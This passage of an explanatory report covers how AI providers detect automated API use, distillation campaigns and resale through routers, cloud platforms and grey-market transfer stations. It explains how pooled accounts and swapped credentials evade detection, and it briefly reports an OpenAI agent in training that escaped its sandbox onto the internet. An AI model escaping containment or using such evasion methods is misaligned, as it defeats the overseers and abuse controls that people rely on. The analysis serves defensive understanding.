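How much this helps depends on what people charge. Some Indonesians received a dollar for opening Claude accounts. At that price, 3,650 people would cost $3,650, plus the work of finding them. Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time, had this problem. Porcelli cites research showing that hidden organisers paid participants for their keys, if they paid at all, and that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. He also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that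 include getting past authentication, at a median price of $25.

Verification can also make someone answerable for what an account does. An ID check gives the provider a name to pass to a court or the police, while a personhood credential only lets the provider suspend the holder. Adler and colleagues accept that a victim would need more than that to sue. If the account is rented, both methods lead first to the lender, who may be able to tell an investigator who paid for it.

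Some supporters of personhood credentials think it is acceptable for an agent to use one. Adler and colleagues suggest using them to show that a real person stands behind an AI assistant, and Porcelli's scheme deliberately lets programs spend their owner's tokens. Under either scheme, the proof could cover all 40 of the developer's requests, as a delegation credential would.

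## Inferring automation from patterns of traffic

An identity check at sign-up doesn't show how an account is used later, but the provider receives every request the account sends. It can compare the timing, number, content and source of these requests with those from other accounts. Providers use such comparisons to look for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

### What a provider can see

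API providers have less evidence of a user's behaviour than websites, where a browser check can record mouse movements and pauses between clicks. An API request contains no record of how it was composed. The provider can still see when the request arrived, the network address it came from, the prompt, the tools the model may call, and the account's payment method.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further indicators from the advisory, including use without idle periods and sudden changes in identifying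 metadata (details that accompany a request, such as the name of the program that sent it). The table combines these with other signals and gives an innocent explanation for each.

| Signal | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady activity day and night | No single person is typing | A monitoring job, or a team in several time zones |
| A new account at its limit on the first day | Someone had the work ready, perhaps after losing another account | A company moving its product from another provider |
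| The same prompt structure thousands of times | A program is filling in a template | A chatbot that wraps every visitor's question in the same instructions |
| Long chains of tool calls | An agent is choosing the next step | A developer who started the agent and is watching it |
| Several accounts with one payment card | One buyer controls them | A company paying for its staff |
| Several accounts at one network address | One machine or relay sends everything | An office, a university or a VPN |
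| A sudden change in metadata | The account has changed hands | A new laptop or a software update |

A provider needs to know what normal use looks like before it can identify unusual use. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A subscription that is busy for all 168 hours of the week is therefore unusual, though the same activity on a company's API account would not be.

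### Why automation proves little on an API

Model APIs exist so that programs can call them. When Anthropic rated agents on its public API for how independently they worked, the highest-scoring ones included agents that check whether computer systems are running, watch an inbox for urgent messages, send meeting reminders and trade cryptocurrency. Such agents can run all night and send almost the same prompt each time. A perfect automation detector would flag all of them, even though the customers are using the API as intended.

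A traffic pattern that suggests automation matters more where the rules forbid automation, as they may on a personal subscription. To enforce a rule against distillation, a provider needs evidence that distinguishes distillers from other customers who automate their requests.

A travel company's chatbot and a distillation campaign could each repeat a long instruction 50,000 times a day, with identical timing. The chatbot's requests would contain travellers' questions about delayed flights and lost luggage, while the campaign's would focus on one ability that its operator wants to copy. The provider would have to read or classify the content to notice the difference, and might still need to look at many requests together.

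### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) describes the best-known attempt to infer automation from traffic patterns. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged campaigns broke Anthropic's ban on distillation and its regional restrictions, which cover China.

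| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
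| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and coordination of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The three campaigns averaged roughly 690 exchanges per account, but the number varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account. Its accounts were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

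The companies got access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude to people who can't buy it directly. Anthropic calls the networks behind these services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers.

#### From a pattern to a company

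Anthropic had to work out which requests belonged to a campaign and who was behind it. To identify the requests, it looked for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities that are valuable in training. It published an example, similar to real ones, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

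DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks the operators were spreading requests over many accounts (load balancing) to get more answers and avoid detection. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out. A tutor might want this too, but thousands of such explanations are more useful for training a model to reason than for most other purposes.

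Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence of central control, because thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to move together so quickly. It doesn't show that the operator was MiniMax, since any large operator that controls its choice of model from one place could switch just as quickly.

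Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details to name the companies. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions. Metadata that points to a particular researcher is much more specific evidence than heavy account activity, but clients can write some metadata themselves, as impostors did when they copied ClaudeBot's headers. Someone could in principle plant a rival's details, but doing so for months while also matching that rival's product plans seems much less likely than an operator forgetting to remove its own traces.

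These findings are Anthropic's own, however. The company published counts and descriptions, but not the metadata, network addresses or original prompts, and it didn't report how many suspicious accounts turned out to be innocent. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the method makes sense, but not whether Anthropic applied it correctly.

### Replies and criticism

In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu (2026) reports that CNN asked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for comment, but includes no reply from any of them. DeepSeek also hadn't publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI, which TechInformed dates to a February 12 memo to a US House committee. The lack of a reply is weak evidence either way, because a company may stay silent for legal or political reasons.

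Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty" and accused it of stealing vast amounts of data to train its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*. His criticism bears on Anthropic's right to complain and does not affect its count of false accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. AI companies routinely distil their own models, so Anthropic's complaint depends mostly on the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

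Anthropic also had a political interest in the findings. It has long supported US export controls on advanced chips, and the success of Chinese models had made those controls look ineffective. As Liu explains, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for the controls, because the Chinese companies' progress depended partly on American models and because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. This interest is a reason to want someone else to examine the evidence, though not a reason to think Anthropic invented the traffic.

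Researchers outside the companies also can't see the traffic that would settle a later dispute, over American claims that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the claims. Some of them pointed instead to the model's technical innovations, but a model can contain real innovations and still have learned from another model's answers.

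In September, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including the three that Anthropic had named, and stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This gives the accusations official backing but may not independently confirm them, since the agencies may have relied on the providers' own records. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used American models including GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1, so R1 as released couldn't have learned from it, though later versions of V3 could have.

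### False alarms when misuse is rare

Anthropic didn't publish error rates for its detectors. As with the search for impostor clients, false flags add up when most users are honest, and matter more as misuse becomes rarer. Suppose a provider checks a million sessions with a detector that catches 90% of those involving forbidden automation and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Share of sessions that are forbidden | Forbidden sessions | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
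|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. When forbidden sessions become 20 times rarer, the correct flags fall by the same factor, but the false ones hardly change because almost every session is permitted anyway. If p is the share of sessions that are forbidden, the last column comes from this formula:

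$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}$$

When p is low, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more offenders. In the second row, even if the detector caught every forbidden session, only 9% of the sessions it flagged would be forbidden. If it kept its 90% catch rate but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of permitted sessions, that share would rise to 47%.

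A provider usually doesn't know p, but it can investigate a random sample of flags. In a sample of 200, it should find about 130 correct flags in the first case and about 17 in the second. Finding what the detector misses is harder. In the second case, the roughly 989,000 unflagged sessions include 100 forbidden ones, so an investigator would have to read nearly 10,000 sessions on average to find one.

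The error rate should affect what the provider does with a flag. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers limit the depth of reasoning they give to suspected distillers, or move them to less capable models without telling them. If only 8% of flags are right, a provider that did this automatically would secretly give worse answers to 11 honest customers for every distiller. Those customers would have little chance to complain, because they wouldn't know about the change. Distillers might notice it, since the agencies warn that some campaigns test answer quality to detect such measures.

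An identity check, unlike a secret downgrade, gives honest customers who are wrongly flagged a chance to correct the mistake. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, signs of resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger an identity check, and the company bans accounts that fail. It blocks requests and bans accounts directly when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign.

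### Combining weak evidence

A single request rarely contains enough evidence for a confident decision. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more often it appears in forbidden traffic than in permitted traffic. Suppose 11% of requests in distillation campaigns include an instruction to explain every step, compared with 10% of other requests. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so one such request provides almost no evidence of distillation.

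Many such requests together can be strong evidence. If they are independent, the provider can multiply their likelihood ratios:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times 1.1^{n}$$

If each request multiplies the odds that an account is forbidden by 1.1, 100 requests from one account multiply them by about 13,800. If one account in 1,000 is forbidden, the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the same operator instead sends one request from each of 100 accounts, the odds for each account are multiplied by only 1.1, and the probability rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. Once the provider establishes that one operator controls all 100 accounts, it can multiply their ratios together and get back to 13,800.

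This is why large networks of accounts are useful to their operators. The following table gives average rates for several campaigns that Anthropic reported after February. The figures in the first row come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the rest come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
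| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

The averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout, so the rates for active accounts were higher if operators kept replacing banned ones. Still, three of the four averages are lower than the 40 requests that the developer's agent sends in 20 minutes to fix one test. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, an average account sent only as much as her agent would in about seven hours. A per-account volume limit would therefore miss much of this traffic unless it were low enough to stop ordinary coding.

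#### What links the accounts

Shared payment cards, network addresses, timing and prompts can link accounts. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic found that every request contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning inside text tags before answering. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this shared prompt let Anthropic attribute the activity on more than 3,500 accounts to one coordinated effort.

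A shared prompt isn't enough evidence by itself, because every copy of a coding harness sends the same standing instructions. Alibaba's prompt was more distinctive because it requested material especially useful for training. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts also used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that hid the traffic's real source. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time.

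Wrongly linking users to one operator can do more damage than wrongly flagging a single user. Suppose a provider treats 100 students as one operator because they share a university's network address. If each student sends one request with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of automation, the provider multiplies these into a combined ratio of about 13,800 and may ban all of them, although none of them did anything unusual.

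The multiplication also fails if the requests aren't independent. A program that fills in a template repeats the same phrase every time, so the hundredth request adds little to what the provider learned from the first. If 100 requests contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the combined ratio is 2.6, not 13,800. A provider that ignores this will become very confident in a wrong conclusion about an honest company whose template happens to contain a suspicious phrase.

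Mixing different customers' traffic in one account weakens the evidence. Suppose an account sends 10 distillation requests with a ratio of 1.1 each and 90 ordinary requests with a ratio of 0.99 each. The product is about 1.05, so the account looks almost neutral. The provider can recover the evidence by grouping requests with similar prompts across accounts before combining their ratios. This requires keeping and comparing customers' requests, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong.

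Some campaigns also spread their requests across several providers. If an operator sends 50 of the 100 requests to each of two providers, each calculates a ratio of about 117, and they get 13,800 only if they combine their data. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the US agencies recommend doing the same. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so an honest customer might lose access to several services because one provider misread its traffic.

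### Human involvement in single API calls

Linking requests is also important for judging whether a person is directing an agent. Anthropic can't reliably group public API requests into sessions, so for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, it had Claude examine each tool call separately, along with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point.

A human seemed to be in the loop in 73% of calls, and Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, like writing a compiler.

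Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference: approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. The method may also contribute, because a simple task often has a person's instruction right before the tool call, while in a long task the last human message may be far back in the conversation.

Claude sometimes detected a human when none was involved, but when it detected none, Anthropic's manual checks nearly always confirmed this. So a provider can be fairly confident that a conversation with no sign of a person was running without one at that point.

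If the provider can tell that two requests belong to the same conversation, the time between them can also rule out human approval, but can't confirm it. Suppose the model asks to run a command and the next request arrives 0.3 seconds later with the output. Nobody had time to read and approve that command individually. If the request arrives after 40 seconds, a person may have approved the command, or it may have taken 40 seconds to run.

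Anthropic also sampled tool calls, not tasks. If nine people each have an agent make one approved call, and one unattended job makes 91, a person is involved in 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the calls. The study therefore can't show what share of customers supervise their agents. A provider would have to reconstruct whole sessions to find out.

Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it can identify when the agent stops to ask the user a question. In about 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason Claude stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. A reply to such a question is better evidence of a person than human text somewhere in the conversation history, although a script can reply too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These results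 may not apply to other companies' agents, which may ask for help in different ways or never ask.

Correctly detecting that a person is involved may not help an investigator. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a China-based studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Those people typed real messages, so a detector that reported human involvement would have been right. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

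## What survives when a request passes through resellers and other intermediaries

The people who wrote to the studio's fake dating profiles didn't need an Anthropic account. Their messages reached Claude through the studio's software, so the studio was the only customer Anthropic could identify. An intermediary is any party that receives a request and forwards it, as the studio did. Most are ordinary businesses, such as applications, cloud platforms and routers (services that offer many companies' models through one API). Each intermediary learns something about a request's origin that the next one in the chain doesn't.

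### One request through four companies

Suppose the developer with the failing test now uses a coding agent that runs as a web application. The application buys model access from a router, which uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models. The agent sends request 23, which contains the output of a test run.

| Party | What it sees | What it can check itself | What it only repeats |
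|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Her login, her messages, and the tool output that led to request 23 | Her password and payment, and whether a message came from her browser just before the request | Her statement of who she is |
| Router | The application's key, the prompt, and a user ID if the application sends one | That the key belongs to a paying account | The user ID |
| AWS | The router's credential, the prompt, and an identifier if the router sends one | The router's account and payment | The identifier, which now comes third-hand |
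| Anthropic, with the model on Bedrock | No prompts | Its contract with AWS | Whatever AWS reports |
| Anthropic, if the router calls it directly | The router's key, the prompt, and an identifier if the router sends one | The router's account and payment | The identifier |

Each sender attaches its own credential, and each receiver checks only that one. The developer's password stops at the application, and the application's key stops at the router. Request 23 still contains the sentence she originally typed, so AWS can read it, but AWS can't tell that she typed it 15 minutes before the request.

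The application could report to the router that no keypress triggered this request, but the fields that intermediaries commonly pass on describe whose request it is, not what triggered it.

In the fourth row, Anthropic made the model but never receives the request. AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team can enter, so the provider can't read Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

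### End-user identifiers

An application can indicate which of its users a request belongs to without naming the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the application should send a string unique to each user, such as a hash of an email address, in a field called safety_identifier. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can send a session ID instead. Anthropic has a similar field, metadata.user_id.

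OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, accepts a "user" value from the application. Vercel, the web-hosting company behind BotID, runs a gateway that translates one identifier into whichever field the provider uses (*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*).

| Service | Must the application send it? | What the value should be | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, but OpenAI recommends it | A hash of a username, email address or internal ID | OpenAI can block one identifier instead of the whole organisation |
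| Anthropic | No | A random ID, a hash or another opaque value | Anthropic may use it to detect abuse |
| OpenRouter | No | A stable ID, hash or pseudonym | If the provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter mixes the value into a hash and sends that |
| Vercel | No | A random ID or a hash, up to 64 characters | Vercel sends it in the provider's own field, including for Claude models on Bedrock |

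The application has a good reason to send identifiers. Suppose it has 10,000 users, and each month one user in 5,000 does something serious enough for OpenAI to block. That averages two users a month, with an 86% chance of at least one. OpenAI can block those two people if the application sends identifiers, but otherwise it can act only against the application, and the other 9,998 users may lose access too.

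If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. If requests include identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, then block that identifier if it is confident of a violation. It currently applies these restrictions to risky biology and chemistry.

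OpenAI can't unblock an identifier. If it blocks an honest person by mistake, the application can restore access only by giving that person a new identifier, which would also let an abuser back in. OpenAI asks applications to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so how well the block works depends on the application's sign-up check.

#### What a hash hides

A plain hash of an email address hides the address from someone who sees only the hash, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. If two applications use the same method, they send the same value for the same person, so the provider can link the two accounts.

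An application can prevent both by adding a secret to the calculation:

$$\text{identifier} = H(\text{secret}, \text{email address})$$

Here H is the hash function. Two applications with different secrets now send different identifiers for one person, so a blocked user can continue at the second application without the provider noticing. Pairwise pseudonyms have the same trade-off.

Intermediaries can also unintentionally make one person look like two to an investigator. When OpenRouter mixes an application's identifier into its own hash, the provider receives a different identifier than it does when the application calls it directly. Vercel cuts identifiers in one API format to 64 characters, while OpenAI's image API accepts 128, so a longer identifier can arrive both shortened and in full.

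#### How a bad identifier shows

A provider can't check that an identifier belongs to a real user. OpenRouter lets organisations register their users' identifiers in advance, but registration doesn't create a login, and deactivating a registered user doesn't block that user's requests.

Some errors are visible in the request counts, however. If an application sends 100,000 requests under 100,000 different identifiers, it is probably generating a new one for each request. If one identifier sends all 100,000 in a day, the application has probably given every user the same value, or one user has an agent that sends many requests. If the application leaves out the identifier, OpenRouter sends one identity for the application's whole account, so a block triggered by one user can affect all of the application's users.

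Even a correct identifier doesn't separate people from programs. All 40 of the developer's requests would have the same value, and so would requests from a job that the application ran for her overnight. Cloudflare's gateway comes a little closer. It adds a user ID to the metadata of requests from logged-in people but not to requests that use a service token, which is a credential for software. This distinguishes two kinds of login, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's personal and service account keys.

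### Promises and abuse reports

Intermediaries also pass contractual obligations from the model provider down to end users. The provider sets conditions for the cloud platform's customers, who must then impose suitable conditions on their own users. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what their end users send, and AWS may look for violations of both its own terms and the model provider's.

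In June 2026, Google Cloud required more specific promises from customers before they could use Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Customers who signed up online had to accept a safety addendum and Anthropic's terms, answer questions about their company and how they planned to use the model, and agree to share their prompts and the model's responses with Anthropic.

These answers give a provider something to enforce, but they describe the customer at sign-up. A router's answers can't describe the thousands of people who will use it later. The router can make its customers promise to follow the same rules, and those customers can ask the same of their own users, but only the two parties to each promise know about it. So AWS can hold the router to its contract without learning who the developer is.

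OpenAI leaves most checks on end users to the application. It suggests requiring people to log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. One application might check passports while another accepts any email address, yet both can send OpenAI user identifiers in the same format. The identifier field doesn't include how the user was checked, so OpenAI would have to ask the developer.

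#### Following a report back to the user

An abuse report has to travel back through the chain one party at a time. If AWS suspects a violation in request 23, it emails the address on the router's account and asks for information. The router then has to identify the application that sent the request, and the application has to identify the user. AWS may suspend the router's access if the router doesn't answer.

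To trace a report back to a user, each party needs records that match its incoming requests to its outgoing ones. If the trace takes three emails or lookups and each takes two days, six days pass before the application can act. If each succeeds 90% of the time, only 73% of reports reach the right user. An intermediary that deletes its logs quickly to protect its customers' privacy will fail to trace more reports.

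The chain can also be longer than the provider expects. An AI practitioner told Tech Planet that companies such as Google and OpenAI usually sell wholesale to authorised resellers in the Chinese market instead of dealing with small customers. Those resellers supply aggregators, which supply developers. If this one person's account is right, the developer is two sales removed from the reseller that has a contract with the provider.

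### Who monitors traffic on a cloud platform

Anthropic's search for distillation depends on comparing prompts across many accounts. It can't compare them on Bedrock because the prompts stay with AWS, although Anthropic briefly had an exception.

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. Anthropic kept them for 30 days and reserved the right to have people review them. It wanted the data to find new kinds of attack that its automatic filters had missed, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

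Many customers had chosen Bedrock because model providers couldn't see their data. A German user said the change would be a "deal breaker". Someone who handled health records said their company had the necessary privacy agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that without its neutrality Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". He also criticised AWS for giving security teams no warning. The new setting went live at the same time as the models, and its log entries appeared under a different source from the one existing Bedrock alarms monitored.

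According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS no longer shares any customer's content with model providers, and it keeps and reviews Fable traffic itself. The old sharing setting still exists, but selecting it doesn't share anything.

| Model and platform | Who keeps the prompts and answers | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | No one | No prompts or answers |
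| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days, if a classifier flags them | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, under the rules of July 2026 | Google Cloud's terms allow up to 30 days | Prompts and answers |

AWS may still keep an image that it suspects shows child sexual abuse, whichever model the customer uses. Some large customers can use the Fable models without retention until the end of 2026. For everyone else, AWS runs automated checks on the stored Fable traffic, and its staff may review what a classifier flags.

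The second and fourth rows concern the same model, so the choice of platform determined whether Anthropic could look for patterns itself. In July, Google Cloud used its own monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms and required customers to share Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic. By September, it offered Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. Customers can pay for the Anthropic-managed version through Google and sign in with Google Cloud credentials, so they can't tell from a Google bill which company runs the service.

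AWS knows its customers' accounts and payments and can compare their use of different companies' models, so it is well placed to notice 500 new accounts with similar traffic. But if it doesn't keep the prompts, as is the case with Opus 4.8, it can compare their content only as they arrive, and an investigator who learns of a suspicious phrase a week later can't search the earlier prompts for it.

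Anthropic can see requests to its own API but not those sent through AWS's Bedrock, so a campaign that used both would leave some of its evidence with each company. In early June, AWS said that it might share classifier metrics with model providers, giving the type of harm and the classifier's confidence but no prompts. AWS no longer mentions this in its description of abuse detection. Even if AWS does share these metrics, Anthropic could learn from them how much misuse there was, but not whether two accounts had sent the same prompt.

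### Transfer stations

Applications, routers and cloud platforms normally have an agreement with the company whose models they use. A transfer station is a grey-market service that resells access to foreign AI models without such an agreement, mainly to users in China. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how one works (2026). The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and points a program such as Claude Code at the station's server, which is outside China. The station forwards each request to Anthropic under one of its own accounts and returns the answer. The customer needs neither a VPN nor a foreign payment card.

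American officials and Anthropic have mostly discussed such services as tools for distillation. Qian thinks they misread the market, because the customers also include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers who want a better model or a lower price. The two views are compatible, because one station can serve both distillers and these other customers, as the 20,000-account network did. A station also has little reason to ask customers how they will use the answers.

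Qian's evidence comes mainly from informal conversations and public discussions, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that some of her claims lack independent confirmation. Matt Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* describes the market similarly, but its principal source was a thread on a Chinese forum (Willison, 2026). Both accounts are better evidence of how the business works than of how large it is.

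The market operates openly. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a daily lottery for API keys whose organisers publish a cryptographic proof that the draw was fair. The ten busiest stations he tracks receive 3.6 million visits a month, according to the extracts skybrian quotes in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. These are website visits, so they don't show how many people buy access or how many requests they send.

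#### Where the access comes from

Few operators run the whole business. Qian describes account merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers, and others who supply payment cards or get accounts through identity checks. The station buys from them and sells to developers, companies and smaller resellers. If a provider shuts down one station, that station's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

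Qian and Lenhard list several sources of cheap access:

- free credits for new accounts
- unused allowances that other customers sell
- discounts meant for companies or universities
- a flat-rate subscription shared among several buyers
- stolen cards, or payments that the buyer reverses after using the service
- support chatbots that answer any question, like the one at Chipotle

Qian couldn't determine how much of the supply comes from shared subscriptions, whose owners broke a contract, and how much comes from stolen cards, whose owners are victims.

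Okta, a company that sells login software, examined a smaller service called Poison Claude, which explains its method on its website. The service collects accounts that have received bonus credit, such as the $100 that AWS gave new customers, sends each request through one of them, and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. Okta found an unprotected page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, Ecomagent, appeared to use Google Cloud, because a sample answer in its documentation had an ID in Google's format. Okta didn't find that format when it tested the service, so the operator may have changed suppliers.

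#### How the prices work

Qian puts the usual price of a dollar's worth of tokens at one yuan, or about 14 US cents, so the customer saves roughly 86%.

Lenhard found a much lower price. One operator offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 cents, per dollar of credit, a discount of about 98%. Lenhard described the offer as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which appears to confuse yuan with dollars and also reverses what the customer pays and receives. A single advertisement doesn't show that customers received what they paid for.

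The quoted prices make some sources of access more attractive than others:

| Source | Value at official prices | What a station could charge for it |
|---|---|---|
| Free credit from Anthropic | $5 | $0.70 at Qian's price |
| Free credit from AWS | $100 | $5 to $15 at Poison Claude's prices |
| Claude Max plan, $200 a month | Over $1,000, by the Hacker News estimate | $140 for each $1,000 used |

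At these prices, Anthropic's free credit would be worth less than the dollar some Indonesians were paid to open a Claude account, while the AWS credit would be worth several dollars. This gives a station a reason to buy cloud accounts even if its customers want only Claude.

The Max plan becomes profitable once customers use about $1,430 worth of tokens in a month. A station that depends on such plans has to keep them busy, so low prices lead to the heavy, steady use that providers look for. The station can spread that use across many plans to make each one less conspicuous, but then it pays for more unused capacity.

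Stations may also make money in other ways. Some give customers a cheaper model than the one they chose, and all can read the prompts and answers they forward. A coding agent's logs would be useful for training another model because they contain source code, long chains of decisions, and tests that show whether the result worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that stations sell access only to attract customers and make their profit by selling logs.

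Qian couldn't verify how common this is or who buys the logs. She found public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source, which could have come from such a trade or from someone with an ordinary account. Either way, a company that saves 86% on its tokens may be giving its source code to an operator it can't identify.

Okta recommends that providers replace permanent API keys with short-lived tokens and require passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, at sign-up. Okta sells both. The tokens would make a stolen key less useful, but a station that controls the account can keep requesting new ones. Passkeys limit the supply of accounts more directly by making automatic registration harder, though Okta accepts that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

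### Relabelling without forgery

A station can replace the evidence of a request's origin without forging anything. The customer's request arrives with a key that the station issued. The station swaps this key for the credential of an account in its pool and forwards the request. Anthropic then checks the credential, the account's payment and the network address. All three can be genuine, but they describe the station or its supplier.

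Like any router, OpenRouter also substitutes its own credential when it forwards a request. Lawful routers and transfer stations can use the same open-source software, such as one-api and its successor new-api, so detecting the software wouldn't show which kind of business is sending the request. A lawful router can pass on an identifier for the end user and follow up an abuse report. A transfer station has a reason not to do either, because doing so would reveal that hundreds of people are using an account meant for one subscriber.

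Checking for an approved application doesn't solve this, because Qian's and Okta's examples include people who use the real Claude Code and change only the address it sends requests to. An identity check also doesn't help when the account holder isn't the customer.

The original sender may be an AI agent rather than a person. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training escaped onto the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot service, as Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*.

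#### How many users become one customer

Pooling makes it hard to recognise individual users or accounts. Suppose a station has 880 customers who each send 50 requests a day, and it distributes the requests evenly among 40 accounts. Each account then sends 1,100 requests a day on behalf of hundreds of people, with an average of only one or two from each person.

Sharing an account among customers, or spreading one customer's requests across many accounts, can reverse the usual signs of automation. If 24 people share an account and each types questions for a different hour of the day, the account is active around the clock and looks automated. If an agent sends 40 requests in 20 minutes through 40 accounts, each account shows only one request, as if a person had asked an occasional question. A provider that judged each account separately could restrict the people and miss the agent.

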